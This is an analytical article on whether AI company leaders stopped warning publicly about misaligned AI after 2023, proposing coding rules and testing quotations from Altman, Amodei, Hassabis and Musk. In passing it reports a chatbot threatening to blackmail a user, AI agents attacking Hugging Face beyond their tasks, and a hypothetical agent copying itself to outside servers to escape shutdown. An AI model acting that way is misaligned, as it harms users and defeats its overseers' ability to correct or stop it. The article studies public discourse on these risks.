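# Did AI executives' public talk of misaligned AI decline after 2023? How to measure it and what the evidence shows

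## The claim that AI executives stopped warning about misaligned AI

A misaligned AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. People have long asked whether such systems might escape human control. The mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control (Veiga, 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running debate*). In 2023, a few months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, the heads of the companies building the technology were among those raising the question in public.

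Many observers hold that these executives then went quiet. In its usual form the claim runs like this: in 2023 the leaders of the top AI companies warned that AI might slip out of human control and even kill everyone, and by 2025 the same people were talking about products, growth and competition with China and hardly mentioned the danger. The claim mainly concerns four men. A company-by-company review, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025), gives a first idea of how they differ. (The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, so it is hardly a neutral judge.)

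- Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, is the usual example; the institute wrote in November 2025 that he "appears to have tempered his warnings".
- Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, leads a company whose leaders, in the institute's judgement, raise extreme risks regularly and without prompting.
- Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, discusses such risks often in interviews and has called deception by AI systems "incredibly dangerous".
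- Elon Musk, founder of xAI, called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014 and in 2025 predicted that AI, and not people, would be in charge in the long run.

On this evidence, the claim fits Altman but fits the other three poorly. However, "extreme risks" covers more than misalignment. Several of the remarks the institute lists for Amodei are about lost office jobs and biological weapons, neither of which requires an AI system to disobey anyone. The institute also softened its judgment of Altman. In July 2025, an earlier edition, *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025), called his tone "notably more optimistic", but the November edition, covering the same material, called it "slightly more optimistic".

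Some versions of the claim are about a different subject, such as regulation. In *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*, the cognitive scientist and industry critic Gary Marcus wrote in May 2025 that Altman "sang an entirely different tune" on returning to the Senate, referring to Altman's resistance to regulation. An executive can oppose a licensing law and still warn about misaligned AI, so a changed position on the law is weak evidence that the warnings stopped.

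### Misalignment, loss of control, misuse and extinction

In this claim, *misaligned AI* does not have to mean powerful AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence written with guidance from more than 100 experts, gives the example of an early chatbot that told a user "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you". Nobody had intended it to produce such messages.

*Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems. For example, an office might let an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, manage its accounts. If the agent copied itself to outside servers, cancelling its password would no longer stop it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the safety report's stricter definition, under which regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". The example would meet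 that definition only if removing the copies were impossible or extremely costly.

*Misuse* is harm that people deliberately cause with an AI that does what they want, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write emails that appear to come from the recipient's bank. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei distinguishes misuse from what he calls "autonomy risks" by asking the reader to imagine that a country of 50 million geniuses has appeared. One worry is that the country has hostile aims of its own, which is an autonomy risk. Another is misuse, where the country follows instructions as mercenaries would, and terrorists or dictators hire it.

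*Extinction risk* is the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans, whether through misuse, misalignment or another cause. When Musk put the chance that "AI goes bad" at 10 to 20 percent in 2024, his audience could not tell from the number alone which of these causes he had in mind.

These categories overlap only partly. The threatening chatbot was misaligned, but its makers could still change it or switch it off. In a November 2026 post, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were "vastly beyond our understanding" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes further and argues that enough disruption can cause people to lose control without any AI system gaining it.

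The useful unit to measure is therefore the *misalignment statement*, a passage in which an executive says that AI systems themselves might act against human intentions or escape human control. This definition includes Altman and Brockman's sentence but excludes warnings about AI-assisted bioterrorism, however alarming.

### The statement of May 2023

People who make the claim usually measure the decline from a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published on 30 May 2023. The statement called on the world to make reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a priority, alongside other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it by the day of publication, according to *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023).

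Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, as did two other company heads of the time, Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection AI and Emad Mostaque of Stability AI. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that nobody from Meta's leadership had signed. Musk did not sign either, though in March 2023 he had signed a different letter, which asked for a six-month pause in developing the largest AI models. When the new statement came out, Fortune reported that Altman had criticised the earlier letter for lacking technical detail about where a pause was needed.

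The statement became the standard reference point. Veiga cites it in a September 2026 news report on the latest warnings, and Capital Brief's opinion article *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* opens with it. But it is an awkward measure of executives' talk of misaligned AI, because its 22 words include nothing about how extinction would happen. Someone could have signed it sincerely while fearing only that terrorists would use AI to make a virus, or only that AI systems would turn on people.

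The statement was deliberately vague. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that it was short so that experts who disagreed about the particular risks or remedies could sign it together. The statement is usually used to mark the peak of the warnings, but it is about extinction risk, and its text alone doesn't show whether it is about misalignment.

The statement was also a one-off. An organisation wrote it and collected signatures, and a chief executive who did not sign a similar statement in 2024 may simply have had none to sign. Hendrycks described the event as a "coming-out" for some leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private. If he was right, the change in 2023 was partly in how openly executives spoke, and their opinions may have changed much less. Altman does not fit this description well, because he had warned in public as early as 2015.

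### Six dates, from 2015 to the end of 2026

The claim took shape before the autumn of 2026, and a reader who knows only its usual form will miss how the story continued.

- **2015:** Altman said that AI would probably "sort of lead to the end of the world", a remark that the Future of Life Institute includes in its record.
- **30 May 2023:** Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed the statement on extinction risk.
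- **8 May 2025:** Altman testified in Congress for the first time in two years, at a hearing that centred, according to Fortune (2025), on winning the AI race against China.
- **January 2026:** Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, which puts autonomy risks at the head of its list of dangers.
- **12 September 2026:** Amodei called for an immediate slowdown in AI development, as Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*, reported that day.
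- **30 November 2026:** Altman and Brockman, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, called for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people.

The claim that AI executives stopped warning about misaligned AI is false for at least two of the four, if "stopped" means stopped for good. Amodei's September essay lists the loss of control over AI systems among the main risks. Altman named losing control of alignment as one of two things that could derail AI progress, as *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future* (Revell, 2026) reported two days later. It is still unclear whether such warnings really declined in 2024 and 2025, and if so, by how much.

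In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that worry about AI risk peaked in 2023 and 2024 and that "the pendulum has swung" since then. He is describing politics and public debate, however, and a decline there does not show that executives said less about misaligned AI.

### Five hypotheses about the apparent silence

If someone found fewer misalignment statements in 2025 than in 2023, at least five hypotheses could explain the difference. More than one could be true, and one may fit Altman while another fits Hassabis, so it is useful to ask what evidence would count against each.

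Executives may have spoken of the risk less, which is what the claim literally means. The relevant measure is the rate of misalignment statements in the speech or text searched, for example per 1,000 words. A raw count can mislead because an executive who gives three times as many interviews may give more warnings while spending a smaller share of his words on them. It would count against this hypothesis if full transcripts of similar appearances showed a rate in 2024 and 2025 as high as in 2023.

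Or the warnings may have returned to a normal level after an unusual year. In May 2023 alone, Altman testified to the Senate for the first time, and he, Hassabis and Amodei met President Biden to discuss AI and signed the extinction statement. An analyst who chooses the highest year as the *baseline*, the earlier period used for comparison, will find a decline even if the numbers only vary by chance. Data from the years before ChatGPT are needed to tell a return to normal from a real retreat. A rate of warnings in 2024 and 2025 clearly below the rate in those earlier years would count against this hypothesis.

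A third possibility is that executives kept warning about AI but shifted to other dangers. In 2025 Amodei said that AI might eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years, and he repeated the warning on television. A listener could reasonably conclude that he was as worried as ever, but a count of misalignment statements would not include these warnings. Such examples do not establish a shift by themselves, because Amodei had already warned Congress about AI-enabled biological weapons in July 2023, close to the supposed peak of talk about misalignment. It would be evidence against a shift if jobs, misuse and other dangers took up no larger a share of executives' words in 2025 than in 2023.

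Perhaps the executives said much the same things and fewer people heard them. News outlets and social platforms pass on some statements and ignore others, and the effects of this *media selection* can be very large. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet when so many others didn't?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares three safety researchers who issued public warnings when they left AI companies. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 reached about 1 million views in 48 hours. Jacob Coxon's post on leaving Anthropic in September 2026 passed 100 million views within days.

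Lichtenberg suggests that public anger about data centers had prepared an audience for Coxon, and that a post can also spread because it is already spreading. None of the three ran a company, and views on a social platform differ from newspaper coverage. Even so, a hundredfold difference in audience between broadly similar warnings is reason enough to distrust any history of executives' talk that relies on what became news. A clear fall in warnings across complete transcripts and essays, collected whether or not anyone reported them, would count against this hypothesis.

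Finally, executives may have given the same answers to fewer questions. A *prompted statement* is one that a speaker makes in reply to a question about the risk, rather than without being asked. Suppose an executive answers eight in ten questions about loss of control with a warning. He will give eight warnings in a year with ten such questions and four in a year with five, though he is just as willing to warn. Altman's two Senate appearances show how the number of questions might fall. In 2023 he was testifying about the dangers of AI and the case for regulating it, and in 2025 he faced what Fortune called "largely friendly and deferential lawmakers" at a hearing about China. It would count against this hypothesis if the same executive answered a smaller share of direct questions about the risk with a warning.

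## What journalists and analysts observed

In early 2024, journalists and analysts began reporting a change in how AI executives talk. The claim that the executives went quiet relies heavily on these reports. Most of the reports describe real changes, but very few are about misaligned AI. The rest concern regulation, the industry's mood, job losses or the use of a single term.

### Talk of catastrophe

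In an early report, the technology newsletter Disconnect (2024) wrote after January's World Economic Forum in Davos that Altman was "changing his message for 2024". It said that in 2023 he had presented AI as an existential threat, and that the public had learned to fear computers that would "decide they want to enslave or kill us". At Davos he said that AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or surpasses people) "will change the world much less than we all think". That claim is about the size of AI's effects and doesn't require a view on whether people would stay in control. Altman also departed from that claim later in the same interview, when he imagined the cost of thinking falling "by a factor of a thousand or a million".

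The most direct observation is from the journalist Garrison Lovely, in Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* (December 2024). Lovely wrote that Altman "has actually begun downplaying the idea of AI-driven extinction". He explains extinction mainly as the case where an AI system overpowers humanity, so his claim comes close to being one about misalignment. His evidence is a handful of quotations:

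- In February 2015, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".
- In an interview in November 2023, he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct."
- In September 2024, he published a blog post, *The Intelligence Age*, that did not mention extinction. The only drawback it specified was upheaval in the labor market.

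Altman sounds more cheerful in the later two. But he made the November remark in 2023, less than six months after signing the extinction statement, so a comparison of 2023 with 2024 would count it as part of the supposed peak. The blog posts also had different purposes. The Future of Life Institute describes the 2015 post as explaining why people should be afraid of machine intelligence, while the 2024 post was about how well things might go.

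Lovely considered Amodei the most sincerely worried of the executives he discussed, Musk aside, and found it notable that "even he is changing his public emphasis". Lovely's evidence for this change was one October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which Amodei described how good the world could become if AI goes well. By Lovely's own account, Amodei wrote it partly to answer his reputation as a "doomer", a usually unfriendly word for someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe.

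Air Street, an investment firm that produces the annual State of AI Report, relied on the same essay. In *Vibe shifts*, published by Air Street Press shortly before Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, the firm recalled that Amodei had "issued Congress a stark warning on biorisk" in 2023 and a year later was writing a "techno-optimist manifesto".

The warning to Congress was about biological weapons, which is misuse, so the contrast, though vivid, can't show that misalignment statements became rarer. Amodei also continued to warn of AI's dangers after the essay. In 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, he said that Anthropic worried mostly about "hardcore misuse in AI autonomy" that could threaten millions of lives, a phrase that mixes misuse with misalignment.

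Journalists sometimes add to the confusion. Lovely recounts an April 2023 interview in which CBS's *60 Minutes* asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about the downsides of AI. Pichai answered that at some point "humanity loses control of the technology it's developing". The correspondent, Scott Pelley, then said in a voice-over that this meant control over disinformation and fake images. Lovely could not tell whether Pelley was paraphrasing Pichai's next words or guessing at his meaning. Either way, the voice-over made a statement about loss of control sound like one about misuse.

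### Support for regulation

The largest group of reports is about regulation, and mostly about Altman. Meyer (March 2025) wrote in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules* that Altman had "begged for AI regulation many times", but that OpenAI now wanted the Trump administration to protect it from state AI laws.

Altman's Senate testimony of 8 May 2025 prompted several similar articles. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript: Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness*, saw a "notable shift in posture". Altman had embraced calls for regulation two years earlier, but now he said it would be "disastrous" to require developers to vet their systems before release. When senators asked about having a federal agency set AI standards, he replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." Marcus, who had testified beside Altman in 2023, wrote a week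 after the 2025 hearing that Altman "is no longer talking about AI regulation, he is actively resisting it". WIRED ran a column on the same subject in 2025, titled *How the Loudest Voices in AI Went From 'Regulate Us' to 'Unleash Us'*.

Only one of these reports also described a change in talk about danger. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S.*, noted that Altman's testimony did not mention AI safety, whereas his comments in 2023 had mentioned it "dozens of times". This is the closest any of the reports comes to a count. But "AI safety" is a broad term that can cover a chatbot's bad medical advice as well as a system that escapes control, and Goldman pointed out that the later hearing was about competition with China.

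Most of these articles describe the same morning in the Senate, so they are not separate pieces of evidence for a trend. Fortune (2025) ran a second article a day after Goldman's that makes the same contrast in much the same words, including the remark that the 2023 hearing had "propelled Altman onto the global stage".

Altman's changed position on regulation is relevant to whether he warned less. In 2023 he told senators that government intervention would be "critical to mitigate the risks of increasingly powerful models". Asking for rules gave him a reason to describe the risks, and someone who wants fewer rules has less reason to mention them. But this only predicts how he might behave, and other executives show that support for regulation and talk of risk are loosely connected. Obsolete notes that when *Good Morning America* asked Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, about extinction in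 June 2023, he called for regulation and did not answer the question. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, has warned that AI posed an "existential risk", by which he meant a great many people harmed or killed, but has also urged the United States to race China to AGI.

OpenAI's position on regulation may have changed less than Altman's public statements about it. Marcus says the company was lobbying the European Union to weaken its AI Act while Altman was telling Congress that he supported regulation.

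By September 2026 Altman was again talking about Congress's failure to act. He told Axios, in *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), that he had expected it to pass a "basic framework" for advanced AI after his 2023 testimony. In the same interview he criticised both "doomerism" in the service of power or a worldview and "blind optimism without an acknowledgment of the risks". A reporter could present him as dismissing the danger or as warning of it, depending on which of these two criticisms they quoted.

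### The mood of the wider debate

Several writers described the general mood more than what anyone said. Axios' *Doomers have lost the AI fight* (2024) appeared in May, when Ilya Sutskever, who had sided with the board members trying to remove Altman the previous autumn, left OpenAI. According to the article, people who thought it a crime to slow AI down were now "calling the shots". It also reported that Altman could still occasionally "sound like a doomer", although he acted like someone who wanted AI to advance as fast as possible. This is almost the opposite of the claim that executives fell silent, since the article described Altman as still giving warnings.

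At the end of 2024, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and critic of what she calls AI panic, wrote in Techdirt that the panic had "reached a peak and then fell down" (*2024: AI Panic Flooded The Zone, Leading To A Backlash*). The people she quotes as spreading it are researchers and campaigners rather than executives of the leading AI companies: Eliezer Yudkowsky, Max Tegmark, Connor Leahy and Dan Hendrycks. Her evidence for the fall is political. She cites second thoughts about the European AI Act, the veto of the California safety bill SB-1047, and an incoming administration less inclined to listen. Altman appears only when he remarks on the European rules that stood in the way of OpenAI's video generator.

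Air Street Press also judged the safety debate "much cooler" in 2024, even though that year's State of AI Report contained its longest section ever on safety research. It was comparing 2024 with 2023, when the AI researcher Yann LeCun was "going into battle every day" on Twitter against people who wanted to pause AI development. The comparison is some evidence of how heated the argument was, but it gives little indication of how often company heads issued warnings.

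One of Air Street's explanations is that technology companies rebranded themselves as champions of American values as Trump's return to office became more likely. If that were the main cause, executives' warnings should have faded during 2024, at several American companies at about the same time. Altman's reassuring remarks of November 2023 and January 2024 came too early to fit this explanation well.

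*AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) reported in August that executives were dropping the term AGI, which Altman now called "not a super-useful term". An executive can stop using the term and still warn about the systems it refers to. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Goldman, "whatever you call this, it's dangerous". Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, thought Altman was dropping the word to avoid regulation. Whatever the reason, a search for "AGI" would find fewer passages in late 2025 than in 2024, and an analyst could easily mistake that for a decline in warnings.

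The essayist Rohit Krishnan published *The AI vibe shift* in Freethink after OpenAI released GPT-5 that August. He sensed a "collective waking up amongst the AI doomers" and attributed it partly to disappointment with the new model. Krishnan has long argued that fears of extinction are fanciful. He notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had expressed such fears two years earlier, but quotes no executive who had since withdrawn them.

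In 2026 Gizmodo's *The CEOs are No Longer (Publicly) Threatening to Replace Humans With AI* described a reversal in what executives said about jobs. After years of predicting that AI would eliminate whole categories of work, they had begun to sound more reassuring. That same year, executives' warnings about AI escaping control became front-page news again, so a single judgement about their "tone" in 2026 would average two opposite changes.

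### Observers who heard no silence

Some writers disagree that there was any quiet period. In April 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house, and Altman responded with a post asking people to "de-escalate the rhetoric" about AI. In Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, the journalist Casey Newton replied that Altman and his fellow chief executives had themselves "spent the past decade speaking about AI in existential terms". (Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.)

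Newton's examples make the fullest case for continuity. The earliest are Musk's 2014 remark "We are summoning the demon" and a 2015 blog post in which Altman speculated that humans "may go away" if they were no longer the fittest species. The others are the extinction statement of May 2023, a 2025 podcast in which Altman compared AI research to the Manhattan Project, and a January 2026 essay in which Amodei wrote "Humanity needs to wake up".

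Newton's list includes nothing from 2016 to 2022, or from 2024, when the silence is supposed to have begun. The 2025 quotation is also not clearly about misalignment. Altman imagined scientists looking at their creation and asking, "what have we done?", and added that it might be great or bad. Newton has shown that the warnings of the mid-2010s were followed by others in 2023, 2025 and 2026, but such warnings could still have become much less common in between.

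Newton's column is also good evidence that executives can warn about AI without their companies supporting regulation. He describes a company that lobbied against SB-1047, pressed the European Union to weaken the AI Act, and backed an Illinois bill limiting its liability for serious harm, although its chief executive "spent a decade sounding the alarm".

Another report directly contradicts the usual claim and mentions misalignment explicitly. The New Republic's *Sam Altman Is Giving OpenAI a Makeover to Woo Democrats* (2026), published the same month, called it "not uncommon" to hear Altman and his competitors voice fears that "misaligned" AI would kill off human civilization. But the article doesn't support this with any dated statement in which Altman says so. Its author thought such fears "pretty silly" and possibly clever marketing, which may have made them more memorable.

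Capital Brief similarly writes that AI founders have "repeatedly" told the public of doom. It opens with Altman quotations from 2015 and 2023, including his 2023 description of the bad case as "lights out for all of us". People who believe such talk has declined would take their "before" quotations from the same years.

The best contrary evidence for early 2024 may come from Axios itself. In February, less than three months before Axios declared that the doomers had lost, its *Behind the Curtain* (2024) described AI as a technology "its own creators admit" could wipe out humanity and urged readers to listen to their warnings. The two headlines are compatible, because the first is about what the creators admitted and the second is about who was winning inside the industry, but a reader who saw only the second would get a very different idea of the year.

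In September 2026, journalists reported a shift in the opposite direction. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, described "nine startling hours" in which the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) asked what technology leaders stood to gain by warning that their own systems could endanger humanity. Veiga wrote that the warnings had "revived" a long-running debate, which implies that it had gone quiet, but only five months earlier Newton had complained that its loudest participants never stopped.

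### What these reports can establish

These reports are useful partly because their writers follow AI closely. A single dated quotation can also disprove a claim that an executive went completely silent, as Amodei's 2025 remark does in his case. Agreement between writers counts for more when they hold opposite opinions and use different evidence. Disconnect regards an AI takeover as a fantasy and Lovely takes it seriously, yet both concluded that Altman was playing down the danger. Disconnect cited Davos, while Lovely cited an earlier interview and a later blog post. Together they make it fairly likely that Altman sounded less alarmed between November 2023 and September 2024. The evidence is much weaker for Amodei, and there is very little for Hassabis or Musk.

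One weakness of this kind of evidence is that writers remember striking quotations and forget dull ones. Altman's 2015 joke about the end of the world appears in Lovely's article, in Capital Brief's and in the Future of Life Institute's record, though the first two leave out his hedge, "sort of". Almost anything Altman says later sounds like a retreat by comparison, yet the same joke helps Capital Brief present him as a man who never stopped predicting doom.

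Writers also share storylines. Air Street, Weiss-Blatt, Goldman and Krishnan all used the phrase "vibe shift", but for four different things: a calmer argument about safety, a new administration in Washington, the retreat from the term AGI, and a more relaxed view of AI's dangers. A reader who remembers only the phrase could easily believe that the four had confirmed one another.

The observers disagreed about when the change happened. Disconnect placed the decline in January 2024. Weiss-Blatt thought the panic was still growing in 2024 before it provoked a backlash, and Krishnan noticed a change only after August 2025. They may have been watching different things, but the differences in timing make it hard to combine their reports into one trend.

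The most serious gap is that none of the writers reports how many interviews, speeches and posts they examined for each year, so a reader cannot tell whether Altman's cheerful remarks were typical of 2024 or just the ones that someone noticed. Lovely came closest to a systematic search, but he compiled the statements of technology executives other than the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose record he considered so well documented that he did not go through it exhaustively. The executives he did cover, such as Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jeff Bezos of Amazon, mostly dismissed the danger from the start and so had few warnings to withdraw.

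## Deciding whose statements count, and which ones

Counting misalignment statements requires rules for recognising one, because readers disagree even about famous quotations. In January 2023 Altman said that the bad case for AI was "lights out for all of us". PC Gamer's *CEO of OpenAI says misuse of artificial intelligence could be 'lights out'* presented this as a warning about misuse. Fortune (2023) put the same words under the heading "Goodbye humanity" and gave no cause. Another reader might assume he meant that AI systems would turn against people. These three readings would produce different counts.

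### Coding rules

Coding here means sorting passages into categories by fixed rules. A passage is a stretch of speech or writing, often only a sentence or two, in which a speaker makes one claim about one danger. A new passage begins when the speaker turns to another danger or takes a different position on the same one.

A whole interview answer would be too large a unit. In the full "lights out" answer (*Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, 2023), Altman also worries about "an accidental misuse case", denies that "the AI wakes up and decides to be evil", and asks for much more alignment work. A coder who had to give the whole answer one label could defend almost any choice.

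Each passage goes into one of five categories, or into two if the speaker ties two dangers together.

- Misalignment or loss of control: AI systems act against human intentions, or people cannot correct or stop them. In his 2015 essay *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman wrote that a machine might wipe people out "in an effort to accomplish some other goal".
- Misuse: people deliberately do harm with AI. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) mentions "mitigating AI applications to bioterrorism".
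- Unspecified catastrophe: the speaker predicts or fears a disaster but does not say how it would happen. In the same text, OpenAI calls the risks of superintelligent systems "potentially catastrophic".
- Jobs: AI takes away work or upsets the economy. OpenAI writes there that "the economic transition may be very difficult in some ways".
- Other: everything else, including calls for regulation that name no danger. One example is the remark by Suleyman, now head of AI at Microsoft, that "there is no path forward without regulation", which VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote.

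The coder also gives each passage separate marks for strength, hedging and stance. Strength is whether the speaker states the danger outright or only implies it. Hedging includes jokes and words such as "probably" and "may". Stance is whether the speaker affirms the danger (treats it as a real possibility) or dismisses it. Without the stance mark, Altman's November 2023 remark, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct", would look like a warning about extinction.

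Some statements could fit more than one category, so coders need rules for them. A commenter on the interview transcript imagined a thief stealing a model from OpenAI and running it recklessly. OpenAI might call that misuse, but the commenter argued that misalignment is what would make it a catastrophe for humanity. Coders should classify such statements by the risks the speaker mentions. A statement that mentions only the thief counts as misuse, but it counts as both if the executive adds that the stolen system might escape the thief's control.

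Loss of control is harder because experts do not agree on what it means. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed existing definitions and found no consensus. The definition in a US Senate bill covers any AI system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". The one in the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, covers only cases with "no clear path to regaining control".

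The choice of definition affects how real passages are coded. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* (2026) acknowledges that its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, showed that agents "can act beyond their assigned tasks". That would be loss of control under the Senate bill but not under the Singapore definition. The Senate bill's lower bar is better for counting misalignment statements, since an AI system can act against human intentions even if someone later stops it. The coder can record severity separately, using the three degrees that Stix and colleagues propose: harm that is fairly easy to contain, great damage that is difficult but possible to contain, and permanent disasters such as extinction.

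Stix and colleagues also distinguish misalignment from "pure malfunctions", in which an AI system simply fails. A warning about a malfunction should count only if the speaker adds that people could not correct or stop the system.

People can also give control to AI systems. Free Press Journal's *People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future* (2026) summarised remarks by Altman as a warning against "surrendering decision-making power to advanced systems". No system escapes human control in that case, so the coder should mark the danger as implied unless the speaker says that people could not take that power back.

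Finally, some mentions of alignment are not warnings. In Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), Altman expects progress on alignment and safety to determine how fast OpenAI moves from now on. He describes a schedule and names no harm, so the passage belongs under "other".

### Ten quotations under a strict and a broad definition

A strict definition counts a passage only if the speaker explicitly states a danger of misalignment or loss of control and affirms it. A broad definition also counts passages that only imply such a danger, as well as warnings of unspecified catastrophe that the speaker affirms. Hedged statements can count under both definitions.

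| Speaker and date | Words | Category | Marks | Counts under | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, February 2015 | "in an effort to accomplish some other goal … wipes us out" | Misalignment or loss of control | Stated, hedged, affirmed | Both | A machine pursues its own goal and kills people on the way |
| Altman, June 2015 | "lead to the end of the world" | Unspecified catastrophe | Stated, hedged, affirmed | Broad only | He gives no cause, and he was partly joking |
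| Altman, January 2023 | "lights out for all of us" | Unspecified catastrophe | Stated, unhedged, affirmed | Broad only | He gives no cause; the misuse he mentions next is a separate, short-term worry |
| Altman, January 2023 | "it's not like the AI wakes up and decides to be evil" | Misalignment or loss of control | Stated, unhedged, dismissed | Neither | He raises the idea of hostile AI in order to reject it |
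| Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, May 2023 | "the risk of extinction from AI" | Unspecified catastrophe | Stated, unhedged, affirmed | Broad only | The sentence they signed names no mechanism |
| Altman, November 2023 | "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct" | Unspecified catastrophe | Stated, hedged, dismissed | Neither | He is reassuring the listener |
| OpenAI, November 2025 | "without being able to robustly align and control them" | Misalignment or loss of control | Implied, unhedged, affirmed | Broad only | The company sets a condition for deploying superintelligence and leaves the danger unstated |
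| OpenAI, November 2025 | "mitigating AI applications to bioterrorism" | Misuse | Stated, unhedged, affirmed | Neither | Terrorists do the harm |
| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" | Misalignment or loss of control | Stated, hedged, affirmed | Both | People lose control, although the AI is aligned |
| Amodei, November 2026 | "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law" | Other | No danger named | Neither | The passage is about policy, whatever he says elsewhere in the essay |

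Of the ten statements, two count as misalignment statements under the strict definition and six under the broad one. The broad count would appear to show a decline, from two in 2023 to one in 2025, while the strict count is zero in both years. The ten are hard cases, not a sample, so the totals don't show how often anyone gave warnings. But the choice of definition would also affect the trend in a large collection if executives in 2023 mostly spoke of catastrophe without saying how it would happen.

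Several verdicts are debatable. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, cited the June 2015 joke as an example of Altman's concern about "AI value alignment", which would make it a misalignment statement. The joke's wording is also uncertain, because Galef and Fortune both quote Altman as saying that AI will "probably most likely" end the world, while other versions include "sort of". A coder who marks hedges should therefore work from a recording when there is one.

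Readers also treat the extinction statement as a warning about misalignment. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes it at the start of an argument that superintelligent AI would very likely pursue the wrong goals. Many signatories may have had misalignment in mind, but a coder who records it as the mechanism they meant is guessing at their beliefs.

OpenAI's sentence of November 2025 is the most borderline case. It implies that unaligned superintelligence would be dangerous without quite saying so, and a coder could reasonably count it. Counting it would raise the strict total from two to three and give 2025 its only entry. Altman and Brockman's sentence supposes that the AI is "perfectly aligned", so it counts only because the category includes loss of control. A study of misalignment alone would exclude it, and the strict total would fall to one.

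Joint statements also need a rule. Counting the extinction statement once for each of the three executives who signed it doubles the broad total for 2023, from two to four. That is right for a study of individuals, but a study of what the public heard should count the statement once.

### Choosing the panel

The panel is the group of executives whose statements the analyst compares across years. It can be the same named people throughout, whoever holds certain jobs at the time, or everyone senior at the companies. The usual claim is that the executives who warned in 2023 later stopped, so the natural way to test it is to follow the same named people.

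The people on such a list change jobs. Suleyman, for example, has moved from Inflection AI to Microsoft since signing the extinction statement. In December 2026, VandeHei and Allen described Hassabis as Google DeepMind's co-founder and chair, and as chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. Both men would stay on a panel of named people, but a panel of chief executives would replace Hassabis with whoever succeeded him in that role.

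Following job titles is better for studying what companies tell the public. OpenAI's chief scientist in 2023 was Sutskever, who signed the extinction statement. By 2026 it was Jakub Pachocki. *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the key points of an essay by Pachocki, including that alignment is "the core problem of AI research". A panel of chief scientists would include someone worried in both years, while a panel limited to the four company heads would leave out both Sutskever and Pachocki.

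Counting statements from all senior staff provides the most material, but the result then depends on who is hired and who likes to publish. In September 2026 Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former Trump administration official, predicted AI agents whose weights (the numbers that make up a model) would not sit in "any single place that a human can pull the plug on". As quoted by Axios, that is a clear statement about loss of control, and counting it would raise OpenAI's total even if Altman had said nothing new.

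The analyst also has to decide how senior a speaker must be to count. *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public* (Burga, 2024) reported a letter in which current and former staff warned about advanced AI. The letter appeared during the supposed quiet period, but a study that tracked only executives would exclude it.

Unsigned company texts also make it harder to compare years. A panel of named people excludes the November 2025 text, which names only OpenAI as its author, but includes the November 2026 memo, which OpenAI published under Altman's and Brockman's names as well as its own. Part of any rise between the two years could then come from a change in who signs, even if Altman had approved every word of both.

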